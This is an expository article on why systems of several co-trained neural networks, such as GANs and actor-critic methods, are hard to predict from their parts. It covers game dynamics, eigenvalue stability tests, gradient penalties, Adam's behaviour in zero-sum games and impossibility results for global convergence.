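# Predicting whole learning systems from their separately trained parts

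## Systems made of several trained networks, and what it means to predict them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes these weights until the outputs serve some purpose. Many learning systems contain several networks. For example, a picture generator may learn from a second network that scores its pictures, and a self-driving car may feed a depth estimator's output into a pedestrian detector. Each network or program in such a system is a component, with its own inputs and outputs and, if it learns, its own training objective.

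In *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, Pfau and Vinyals (2016) described these systems as several models that pass information to one another while each minimises its own loss, with no single objective for the whole system. They added that ordinary training methods often oscillate or collapse onto useless solutions in such systems. An engineer can therefore understand every component and still be wrong about the whole. The size of her error depends on how the builders combined the components, what she wants to predict and what she knows about each component.

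### Losses, policies and shifting inputs

A loss is a number that measures how badly a network does its task, such as the average gap between the depths it predicts and the true ones. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which lists how sensitive the loss is to a slight change in each weight, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, starts at the output and works back layer by layer. If network A feeds network B, backpropagation can continue through B into A, so that A can be trained on B's loss.

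Some tasks have no correct answers to compare with. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The program chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives a probability for every available action in each state of the environment. Training aims to find a policy that collects a lot of reward over time.

Distribution shift is a change in a network's inputs between training and use, such as when a detector trained on daytime photographs gets pictures taken at night. With a single network, the shift comes from the outside world. In a system of several networks, it can also come from a neighbouring component that has been retrained or is still learning.

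### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, sets two networks against each other to produce realistic data. In the version that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, published, the generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$, such as an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and returns $D(x)$, an estimate of the probability that the image came from the real training data. Both train on one quantity:

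$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first average, over real images, is high when $D$ gives them a high probability of being real, and the second, over generated images, is high when $D$ gives them a low probability of being real. Discriminator updates push $V$ up and generator updates push it down, which is why the objective is called minmax.

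The discriminator receives both real and generated images. The generator receives only noise and, as the overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) stresses, has no direct access to real images, so it learns about them only through gradients passed back through the discriminator. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) argues that the set-up is better described as a game than as an optimisation problem, because each network's loss depends on the other network's weights, which it cannot control.

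Training alternates between $k$ updates of the discriminator and one of the generator. Fully training the discriminator after every change in the generator would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, lead to overfitting (a good fit to the training examples but a poor one to new data). Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$. They also suggested training the generator to maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimizing $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$. Early samples are so poor that the discriminator classifies them as fake with near certainty, which makes the original term flat and gives the generator almost no gradient. The alternative keeps the same fixed point and gives much stronger gradients at the start. According to Pfau and Vinyals, it was the usual choice by 2016. The two losses in a typical GAN are therefore not exact negatives of each other, unlike those in the minmax formula.

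### Actor-critic methods

An actor-critic method splits reinforcement learning between an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value of a state, meaning the future reward expected from that state under the current policy. In *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis motivated the split by describing the weaknesses of methods that use only one of the two. An actor-only method estimates from trial runs how performance changes with the policy's weights. Those estimates can be very noisy, and each new one makes no use of the earlier ones. A critic-only method may learn a good approximation of the values and still lack any reliable guarantee that the resulting policy is close to optimal.

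*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out a simple version. After each action the training program computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the action, $r$ is the reward, $V$ is the critic's estimate, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the critic put the value of $s$ at 10, the action brought a reward of 1, the critic puts the value of $s'$ at 12, and there is no discount. Then $\delta$ is 3, and things went better than forecast. The update raises the critic's estimate for $s$ and makes the actor more likely to repeat the action there. A negative $\delta$ does the reverse.

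The critic receives states and rewards and minimises its forecasting error. The actor receives states and the critic's signal, and its updates favour actions with a positive $\delta$. Unlike the two networks in a GAN, the actor and critic do not have conflicting aims, though Pfau and Vinyals showed that a GAN can be written as a modified actor-critic system. The value of a state depends on what the actor will do next, so the critic's target changes as the actor changes. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) points out that the critic must therefore keep training.

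Two surveys, *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), describe actor-critic methods as popular in industrial process control and in transport. Language-model training has partly moved away from these methods. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that training for reasoning has converged on replacing the critic with a baseline computed from several sampled answers to the same prompt. The critic in that setting is a second model as large as the policy, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) says it was dropped because of the computing resources it requires.

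### Where the ideas came from

Actor-critic methods have the longer undisputed history. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* traces them to a two-part system that Barto and colleagues used to balance a pole in 1983. It credits Konda and Tsitsiklis with the first convergence proof, in 2000, for versions in which the critic only approximates the values.

The origin of GANs is disputed. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, argues that they are a special case of his own earlier work. In his 1990 systems, a controller network chose actions and a world model predicted their effects. The controller's reward was the world model's prediction error, so it learned to seek out whatever the model could not yet predict. He argues that such a system becomes a GAN if each trial consists of a single output, the controller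 receives no input from the environment, a real image replaces the output in a fixed share of trials, and the model predicts only one bit, whether the output belongs to a given set of images. The objectives clearly match, since in both cases one network raises the error that the other lowers. But the 1990 systems were meant to explore an environment, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to reproduce a data distribution and proved where an ideal version of their game ends up.

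Schmidhuber also objects to how the 2014 paper describes predictability minimization, his 1991 method in which an encoder raises a predictor's error. As he quotes it, the paper described the competition between encoder and predictor as only an aid to some other task. He replies that his experiments included networks trained on the competition alone.

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, applied the idea of many local losses to the brain. They hypothesised that different brain areas optimise different cost functions, that these functions change as the brain develops, and that one area can generate the cost function for another. An area might first learn to detect faces from a crude rule, such as two dots above a line, and later learn facial expressions using error signals from areas that process social reward. They gave adversarial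 networks as a machine-learning example of a cost generated inside the system, and sketched experiments to test their hypotheses about the brain.

### Three ways to build a system

Co-trained components learn at the same time, each changing the data or gradients the other receives. In a GAN, the standard example, each generator update changes the images the discriminator classifies, and each discriminator update changes the gradients the generator receives.

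Builders can also train components in sequence, each using the output of one that is already trained. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies a chain of this kind for self-driving cars. The first network compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates each pixel's disparity, which is how far a point shifts between the left and right images. Nearer objects shift more. A fixed formula turns the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and detectors for cars and pedestrians train on that cloud. No learning signal runs back from the detectors to the disparity network. The paper gives practical reasons for such a design: a cloud provider may own the first model, the parts may run in incompatible software, or thousands of other models may depend on the first one.

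Finally, builders can combine frozen components, whose weights no longer change. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) examined an image-captioning system with three separately trained parts. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture. A language model, which never receives the picture, turns the words into 500 candidate captions. A reranker then picks the caption that fits the picture best.

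The same two networks can change from one arrangement to another. *Unlocking the Critic* first trained an actor and a critic together in the usual way, then froze the critic and continued training the actor with the critic's calibrated estimate as its only reward.

### Four things one may want to predict

One may ask whether training settles or the weights keep moving, and where it settles if it does. One may also ask how well the finished system performs on some test, and which behaviours it shows, including habits the test does not measure.

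On settling, the 2014 GAN paper proves that the generator's distribution converges to that of the data if both networks have enough capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Schmidhuber calls this a greatly simplifying assumption, because in practice training almost always relies on gradient descent, and Goodfellow and colleagues admit that real networks lack the guarantee. On location, the paper proves that the ideal game has a single solution, in which generated and real data have the same distribution and $D$ outputs ½ everywhere. On performance, it reports a likelihood score of 225 for handwritten digits, against 214 for the best rival, and 2057 for faces, where a rival reached 2110. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that this measure is unreliable for high-dimensional data. On behaviour, they describe a "Helvetica scenario", in which a generator trained too long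 without updates to the discriminator maps many different noise inputs to the same image and loses variety. This failure can't be predicted from the theorem about the solution, because at the solution the generator reproduces the full variety of the data.

When the components are frozen, there is no training to predict, only performance and behaviour. Nushi and colleagues studied an image-captioning system by paying online workers to correct one component's output by hand, running the rest of the system on the corrected output, and having workers judge the new captions. On 1,000 images, 57.8% of the original captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector's output raised the share to 68.0%, correcting the language model's to 59.3%, and correcting the reranker's to 73.6%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. Correcting all three raised the share to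 86.9%. The separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the joint gain of 29.1, so on average the gains were almost additive.

Correcting a component's mistakes did not always improve the captions. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Removing that mistake made the caption worse, because the language model gave a bear in glasses a low probability and produced a sentence about a person instead. Correcting only the detector's activity words lowered the overall share from 57.8% to 57.1%, though a difference of seven images in a thousand may be noise.

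### Two senses of knowing a component

Knowing a component can mean knowing its score on one test, or knowing how it responds to every input the other components might send it.

The score can mislead badly, as the driving system shows. When Wu and colleagues trained the disparity network with a different loss, its average test error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors on its new estimates. The average precision of one car detector (higher is better) fell from 39.91 to 38.75, and that of a pedestrian detector of the same design fell from 34.42 to 27.64. The drop for cars is small, but the car detector reached 68.06 with perfect disparities, so its precision could have risen a lot.

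The average error did not show that the disparity error had fallen from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but risen from about 1.1 to 1.2 at greater distances, and most cars are fairly far away. The pedestrian result probably had another cause. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new estimates were better, but the detector also trained on distant pedestrians, whose point clouds had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues left the distant pedestrians out of the training data, the detector did better with the new disparity network than with the old one, scoring 34.20 against 30.53. Whether the new network was an improvement depended on the detector's training data, so no test of the disparity network alone could have settled the question.

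Knowledge of the full response can do much better. The best response of a component is the setting it would reach if the others stood still. For the discriminator, Goodfellow and colleagues worked it out for every possible generator:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ measure how often the image $x$ turns up in the real and in the generated data. If the generator produces an image three times as often as it occurs in reality, the best discriminator outputs ¼. With this formula in place of $D$, the generator's objective becomes

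$$C(G) = -\log 4 + 2 \cdot \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far two distributions differ and is zero only when they coincide. The single solution of the ideal game follows at once. One component's response, known completely, yields an exact prediction about the whole.

Engineers rarely have such a formula. Wu and colleagues note that learned models lack the explicit specification that comes with a well-designed software module. Engineers therefore have to estimate a real network's response from samples. The formula also assumes that the discriminator has fully adapted to the current generator. When each network gets one update at a time, the discriminator usually hasn't, and how far it lags depends on its learning rate and the images it has received. The response of a component that is still learning therefore has to include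 how each input changes its weights. For example, two discriminators that currently classify every image the same way can cause the same generator to train differently if one of them learns faster.

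## Why two learners that each improve can fail to settle

When a single network follows the gradient of its loss, every small enough step lowers that loss, so the loss measures progress. Two networks with different losses have no such shared measure. A step that lowers one network's loss can raise the other's, so the pair can keep moving forever even though each update, taken alone, lowers the loss of the network that made it.

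The game vector field describes the joint motion. Put the weights of both networks in one list, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, and write down the direction in which gradient descent moves each part:

$$v(w) = \big(-\nabla_{w_1} L_1(w),\; -\nabla_{w_2} L_2(w)\big)$$

A training step with learning rate $h$ replaces $w$ by $w + h\,v(w)$. With a single loss, $v$ always points downhill on one surface. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* that with two losses, there is no reason to expect $v$ to be the gradient of any single function. A path that follows a game vector field can therefore circle back to its starting point, which is impossible for a path that always runs downhill on one surface.

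### The game f(x, y) = xy

The simplest example has two learners with one weight each. One changes $x$ to lower $xy$, and the other changes $y$ to raise it, so their combined update is $v = (-y, x)$. Both updates are zero only at $(0,0)$. This point is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither learner can do better by changing only its own weight.

The direction $(-y, x)$ is always at a right angle to the line from the solution to the current point. Infinitely small steps would therefore trace a circle. Steps of finite size leave the circle along its tangent and land slightly outside it. Take a step size of 0.1 and start at $(1, 0)$. If both learners update at the same moment, the next point is $(1, 0.1)$, at distance $\sqrt{1.01}$ from the solution, and the one after that is $(0.99, 0.2)$, at distance 1.01. In general

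$$(x - hy)^2 + (y + hx)^2 = (1 + h^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

so each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}$, and 100 steps multiply it by about 1.64. A smaller step size slows the growth without stopping it.

If the learners take turns, so that $y$ responds to the value $x$ has just taken, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 - 0.1xy$ stays exactly constant. The distance therefore can't grow without limit or shrink to zero.

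Damping $y$ with a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma y^2$ for moving away from zero changes the outcome. The simultaneous update for $y$ becomes $y + h(x - \gamma y)$. The table gives the distance from the solution as a fraction of the starting distance, with step size 0.1 and a start at $(1,0)$.

| Updates | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous, no damping | 164% |
| Alternating, no damping | between 97% and 103% at every step |
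| Simultaneous, damping $\gamma = 1$ | 0.76% |
| Simultaneous, damping $\gamma = 2$ | 0.04% |
| Simultaneous, damping $\gamma = 10$ | 37% |

The exact figures depend on the starting point. With $\gamma = 1$, starting at $(0,1)$ leaves 1.07% of the initial distance. Convergence is slow under very strong damping because the damping holds $y$ at about a tenth of $x$, so $x$ moves by only 1% of its value per step.

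### The eigenvalue test

The game Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the game vector field $v$. Each entry measures how much a small change in one weight changes another weight's update direction. Near a point where $v$ is zero, one simultaneous step of size $h$ multiplies the small displacement from that point by $I + hJ$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

The eigenvalues of $J$ determine how repeated multiplication changes the displacement. A real eigenvalue belongs to a direction in which $J$ only stretches or shrinks. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and belong to a plane in which $J$ also rotates. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ contributes a factor of $1 + h\lambda$ per step, and the displacement dies out if all these factors have absolute value below 1.

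Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, state the resulting test. If all eigenvalues have negative real parts, training converges at a geometric rate, provided that it starts close enough and uses a small enough learning rate. A positive real part rules out local convergence. If all real parts are zero, the eigenvalues alone don't settle the matter for infinitely small steps. (Several papers define $v$ with the opposite sign, so that stable points have positive real parts. The convention here is the one in which $v$ is the direction of the update.)

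The undamped $xy$ game has eigenvalues $\pm i$, and the factor $|1 \pm 0.1i|$ is the $\sqrt{1.01}$ found above. With damping they become

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - 1}$$

For $\gamma = 1$, the real part is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the factor per step is $\sqrt{0.91}$, or about 0.954. At $\gamma = 2$, the square root is zero, so there is no rotation.

The learning rate $h$ may have to be very small, because the factor is below 1 only if $h < 2|\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda| / |\lambda|^2$. A pair of eigenvalues at $-0.01 \pm i$ passes the test but needs a learning rate below about 0.02, and this limit falls towards zero as the pair approaches the imaginary axis.

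### Separating the pull from the rotation

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, $S = \tfrac{1}{2}(J + J^\top)$, and an antisymmetric part, $A = \tfrac{1}{2}(J - J^\top)$, where $J^\top$ is $J$ with rows and columns exchanged. Balduzzi and colleagues used this split to define two classes of games. In a potential game, $A$ is zero everywhere, and simultaneous descent on all the losses amounts to descent on a single function. In a Hamiltonian game, $S$ is zero everywhere, and the motion conserves $\tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|^2$. For the $xy$ game, this quantity is half the squared distance from the solution, so the motion follows a circle around it.

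Learners can conflict without any rotation in their training. In one of the paper's examples, the losses are $x^2 + y^2$ and $-(x^2 + y^2)$, which are exact opposites, but there is no rotation because the game is a potential game with hidden function $x^2 - y^2$. Training still fails to settle because $y$ goes to infinity.

For the damped $xy$ game the split is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & -\gamma \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -\gamma \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

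Damping acts only on $y$. Nothing pulls the weight $x$ directly towards zero, but the rotation keeps turning an error in $x$ into an error in $y$, which the damping then removes. Someone who studied only the $x$ learner would find no reason for it to converge.

The split also suggests a training method. In a Hamiltonian game, descent on $\tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|^2$ leads to a local Nash equilibrium if $J$ is invertible and $\tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|^2$ grows without limit far from the origin. In other games, the same descent may end at an unstable point. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore proposed symplectic gradient adjustment, which adds a correction based on the antisymmetric part to the ordinary gradient and includes a rule for choosing the correction's sign. On a small GAN test, this method converged quickly, while simultaneous descent failed completely.

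*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) notes that the split survives any rotation of the coordinates, so it doesn't depend on how one lists the weights. However, it splits the matrix at each point, not the game itself. According to *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024), a game's vector field cannot in general be written as the sum of the vector fields of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game, so one can't solve the two easy games separately and add the answers.

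### The Dirac-GAN and gradient penalties

Mescheder and colleagues built a minimal GAN, the Dirac-GAN, to show that the $xy$ problem arises in GANs too. The only real data point is 0, and the generator always outputs a single number $\theta$. The discriminator gives any $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a higher score marks $x$ as more likely to be fake. The generator is trained to lower $f(\psi\theta) + f(0)$ and the discriminator to raise it, where $f(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t})$. Since the slope of $f$ at zero is ½, the game near its solution behaves like the $xy$ game scaled by ½, with eigenvalues $\pm i/2$.

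Suppose $\theta$ starts above 0. The discriminator's slope $\psi$ grows, which drives $\theta$ down towards the real data. The slope is steepest when $\theta$ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The slope then has to fall below 0 before it can push the generator back, and the cycle repeats on the other side.

With infinitely small steps, $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant. Simultaneous updates move away from the solution at every learning rate, and alternating updates followed stable cycles in the experiments. The best-response calculation that solved the ideal GAN does not work here, because for any $\theta$ other than 0 the discriminator can always gain by making its slope steeper, so it has no best response.

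Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved local convergence for GANs whose real and generated data both spread through the whole space of possible inputs. Natural images probably occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel patterns, as the number 0 occupies a single point on the line. Even when the generator matches the real data exactly, the loss doesn't push the discriminator to flatten its slope in directions that lead off the sheet, and any remaining slope pushes the generator's output off it.

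The remedy is to charge the discriminator for that slope. Mescheder and colleagues analysed two penalties:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real } x}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated } x}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big]$$

For the Dirac-GAN, both penalties reduce to $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\psi^2$, the damping term from the $xy$ game. For larger GANs, they proved that training with either penalty converges locally, at a geometric rate or better. The theorem assumes that some setting of the generator reproduces the data exactly, and that the discriminator at the solution outputs 0 on and around the data. It also requires some smoothness near the solution and a discriminator expressive enough to detect any small departure of the generator from the data. Training has to start near the solution with small learning rates, so the theorem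 doesn't cover runs that begin from random weights.

In practice, the penalties gave slightly better results than unpenalised training on two-dimensional test data. On a thousand classes of photographs, and on faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the generated images quickly lost variety without a penalty, while training with $R_1$ stayed stable. However, a method that fails on the Dirac-GAN can still work on real images. WGAN-GP, a popular variant that pulls the discriminator's slope towards 1 instead of 0, also fails to converge on the toy problem, but Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have used it successfully.

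### Rotation in trained GANs

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) measured whether GANs of useful size rotate. They trained GANs with two different losses on a toy mixture of two bell curves, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small colour photographs (CIFAR10). For each GAN, they drew a straight line through weight space from the random starting point to the best point found in training, and extended it a little further. They then computed the cosine of the angle between this line and the game vector field at points along the line. If the end point only attracts, the cosine changes sign as the line passes it. If there is only rotation, the cosine has a bump there instead, because the field runs sideways to the line.

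A bump appeared in every case, and on the image datasets it came with a sign switch, which means there was both attraction and rotation. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian also indicated rotation, with large imaginary parts throughout. For the original GAN loss, they clustered near the imaginary axis, where passing the eigenvalue test requires very small learning rates. For WGAN-GP, they lay further to the stable side.

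Most of the end points passed the eigenvalue test but were not Nash equilibria. Berard and colleagues computed the largest eigenvalues of each network's own matrix of second derivatives, holding the other network fixed. The generator was always at a saddle, a point where its loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so it could have lowered its loss by moving away even with the discriminator frozen.

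Their small example explains how such a point can be stable. The generator has two weights and the discriminator has one, $\varphi$, with losses

$$L_G = (\theta_2 - \varphi\theta_1 - 1)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \varphi\theta_2 - 1)^2, \qquad L_D = \varphi(5\theta_1 + 4\theta_2 - 9)$$

At $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 1$ and $\varphi = 0$, the generator can lower its loss by changing $\theta_1$ in either direction. But as soon as it does, $\varphi$ changes too and rotates the saddle-shaped loss surface, so the direction that lowered the loss now raises it. The eigenvalues of the full system are about $-0.18$ and $-0.41 \pm 3.27i$. All have negative real parts, so the point is stable. Similarly, a ball on a saddle-shaped surface can stay at the centre if the surface spins fast enough.

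This is direct evidence against judging the system by its parts. Testing the generator against a frozen discriminator would have classified these points as unstable, yet the joint system stayed there and produced good images. The reverse error is also possible. In a game whose losses aren't exact opposites, a point can be a Nash equilibrium and still repel the joint dynamics. The measurements are incomplete, since a few end points failed the eigenvalue test yet performed about as well as the others, and straight lines through weight space cover only a small part of it.

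### R3GAN

The convergence theory has had some influence on the design of later GANs. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, set out to replace the many ad-hoc tricks in image GANs with a loss that provably converges near its solution. Their system, R3GAN, scores each generated image relative to a real one:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,x}\big[f\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\big] + \text{penalties } R_1 \text{ and } R_2 \text{ on the discriminator}$$

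The generator lowers $L$ without the penalties, and the discriminator raises $L$ minus the penalties. The pairing with real images is meant to preserve variety and does not by itself help training converge. On the Dirac-GAN, the paired loss has the same vector field as the ordinary one, so training goes round in the same circle. Huang and colleagues proved that adding either penalty gives the relevant eigenvalues negative real parts, under nearly the same assumptions as the 2018 theorem. The discriminator may now settle at any constant value on the data, because the loss depends only on differences between its outputs.

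In theory, $R_1$ alone is enough to make training converge if it starts close to the solution. In an experiment on a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, training with $R_1$ alone diverged early with both the ordinary and the paired loss. For the paired loss, no penalty strength between 0.1 and 100 helped. With both penalties, training was stable, and the ordinary loss covered 693 of the 1,000 kinds while the paired loss covered all of them. The paper's explanation seems right: early in training the generated images are far from the real ones, so a penalty on real images hardly restrains the discriminator near the generated images.

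R3GAN scores well on the usual measure of image quality, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of real and generated images computed by a pretrained classifier. Lower is better. On 256 by 256 pixel images of faces, R3GAN scored 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, the older GAN it was developed from. On 64 by 64 photographs from ImageNet, R3GAN scored 2.09 with one network pass, while EDM, a diffusion model (which generates an image by removing noise in many steps), scored 2.23 with 79. Some GANs with discriminators pretrained on ImageNet score lower still, though that pretraining makes their images look better on FID than they are.

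Most of R3GAN's measured gain came from its architecture rather than its convergent loss. In a shorter training run, Huang and colleagues first stripped StyleGAN2 of its tricks, which worsened its FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss then lowered it to 11.65, and modern network designs lowered it to 7.05. They argue that the stable loss made the new architecture possible, which is plausible, but the stripped version already used $R_1$ and trained stably. They haven't tested R3GAN on higher-resolution ImageNet images or large text-to-image tasks.

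### Adam in zero-sum games

Most GAN training uses Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, with a memory set by $\beta$, and divides it by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, with a memory set by $\rho$. A small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the division from blowing up. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, worked out when this method converges if one learner lowers a function and the other raises it. In the continuous-time model they derived, the step size has to satisfy

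$$h < \frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1-\beta)\,|\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda|}{(1+\beta)\,\big((\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda)^2 - (\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda)^2\big)}$$

for every eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the plain game whose imaginary part exceeds its real part in size. They proved a similar condition for Adam itself.

The largest safe step size shrinks as $\beta$ grows. In ordinary minimisation a larger $\beta$ lets Adam use larger steps, so experience with single networks is misleading here. In this formula, lowering $\beta$ from the common value of 0.9 to 0 makes the limit 19 times as large. If the real part is zero, no positive step size is safe. Adam therefore diverges on the undamped $xy$ game, and on all games of the form $x^\top A y$, whatever its settings.

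The condition can be strict even with damping. For the $xy$ game with $\gamma = 1$, plain gradient descent converges at any step size below 1. For Adam with $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the exact condition limits the step size to $10^{-4}$ at $\beta = 0$ and about $7 \times 10^{-6}$ at $\beta = 0.9$. The gradients vanish near the solution, so Adam divides by a very small number and its effective step size becomes very large.

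These theorems assume exact gradients, a local Nash equilibrium nearby, at least one eigenvalue with a dominant imaginary part, and a condition on the eigenvectors that fails only in exceptional cases. Real GAN training uses noisy gradients from small batches, and Berard's measurements suggest it may not end at a Nash equilibrium. However, Feng and colleagues trained GANs with noisy gradients on two image datasets and found that smaller $\beta$ and larger $\rho$ gave smaller gradients and better image scores. Earlier experiments had led to the same choice in R3GAN, which sets $\beta$ to 0.

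### What no training method can guarantee

All the positive theorems so far are local. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, recalls that for a single loss, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches a point of zero gradient from any start, if the loss is smooth enough, rises to infinity far from the origin and has only isolated points of zero gradient. He then proves that no reasonable method can guarantee this for two losses. By "reasonable" he means only that the method stops nowhere except where all the gradients are zero, and that it almost never settles at a strict maximum, where every learner could improve by moving in any direction.

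The proof is a single example:

$$L_1 = \frac{x^6}{6} - \frac{x^2}{2} + xy + g, \qquad L_2 = \frac{y^6}{6} - \frac{y^2}{2} - xy - g, \qquad g = \frac{y^4}{4(1+x^2)} - \frac{x^4}{4(1+y^2)}$$

Both losses are smooth and rise to infinity in every direction, and their interaction terms cancel when the losses are added. Both gradients vanish only at the origin, which is a strict maximum for both learners. The eigenvalues there are $1 \pm i$, so gradient descent spirals outwards, while the sixth powers in the losses push it back when it is far away. A reasonable method must therefore either cycle or run off to infinite losses. A better algorithm can't fix this, because the game has no acceptable point to converge to.

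Adding a strict minimum to the game doesn't help much. For any reasonable method and any fixed, bounded and continuous distribution of starting points, Letcher constructed a game whose only point of zero gradient is a strict minimum, but training misses it with probability as close to 1 as one likes. He does this by shrinking the region around the minimum until almost no run starts inside it. He also built a zero-sum game in which many existing methods, including symplectic gradient adjustment, almost surely cycle at small learning rates.

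Without restrictions on the losses, the weights can move in as complicated a way as any smooth dynamical system, a result Letcher cites as a known lemma. For any smooth rule that assigns a velocity to each weight, we can give every weight its own learner, with a loss whose slope in that weight is minus the assigned velocity. In the limit of small steps, gradient descent on these losses follows the rule, even if the rule is chaotic.

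Computing an equilibrium directly, without simulating the training, does not work in general. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Daskalakis and others that finding Nash equilibria is PPAD-hard, which means no fast general method is known, even when a solution certainly exists. With neural networks, a Nash equilibrium may not exist.

These are worst-case results, and restricting the class of games can restore convergence guarantees. Letcher lists several classes for which researchers have proved that at least one algorithm converges globally, including potential games, Hamiltonian games and certain games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. None of these classes covers GANs. His counterexamples have two weights, and he leaves open whether training GANs with millions of weights can fail to settle in the same way.

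## What changes when the parts learn at different speeds

In most of the examples so far, both learners had the same learning rate. If one learns much faster, it has time to settle before the other has moved far, and the pair becomes easier to predict. We then need to track only the slow learner, provided we know the fast one's best response to every setting of the slow one. The timescale ratio $r$, the fast learner's learning rate divided by the slow one's, determines how accurate this simplification is and can also determine whether training converges.

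### The same two parts at different ratios

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, give a small game in which everything depends on the ratio. The part that matters has two weights. One learner changes $a$ to lower the function $f$, and the other changes $b$, with a learning rate $r$ times as large, to raise it:

$$f(a,b) = -\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 - ab - \tfrac{1}{4}b^2$$

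In the limit of small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$a' = a + b, \qquad b' = -r\left(a + \tfrac{b}{2}\right)$$

and both rates are zero only at $a = b = 0$.

If we hold $b$ at 0, the first equation becomes $a' = a$ and any error in $a$ grows without limit, so the slow learner looks unstable when tested against a frozen partner. But for any fixed $a$, the fast learner moves to its best response, $b = -2a$. Substituting this into the first equation gives $a' = -a$, and the error shrinks to zero.

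If both learn at the same speed, the second calculation gives the wrong answer. At $r = 1$, the matrix of coefficients in the two rate equations has the eigenvalues $(1 \pm i\sqrt{7})/4$, so the pair spirals outward and its distance from the solution grows about elevenfold on each turn. (Fiez and Ratliff define the game Jacobian with the opposite sign, so their eigenvalues for this pair are $(-1 \pm i\sqrt{7})/4$.) In general, the two eigenvalues add up to $1 - r/2$ and their product is $r/2$. Because the product is positive, both real parts are negative exactly when the sum is negative, that is, when $r$ is above 2. On its own, $a$ moves away from the solution at rate 1, while $b$ returns to its best response at rate $r/2$, so the pair converges only if $b$ returns faster than $a$ moves away.

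| $r$ | Eigenvalues | Outcome | Upper limit for the learning rate of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.25 \pm 0.66i$ | spirals outward | no rate works |
| 2 | $\pm i$ | closed loop for infinitely small steps | no rate works |
| 3 | $-0.25 \pm 1.20i$ | spirals inward slowly | 0.33 |
| 10 | $-2 \pm i$ | spirals inward quickly | 0.80 |
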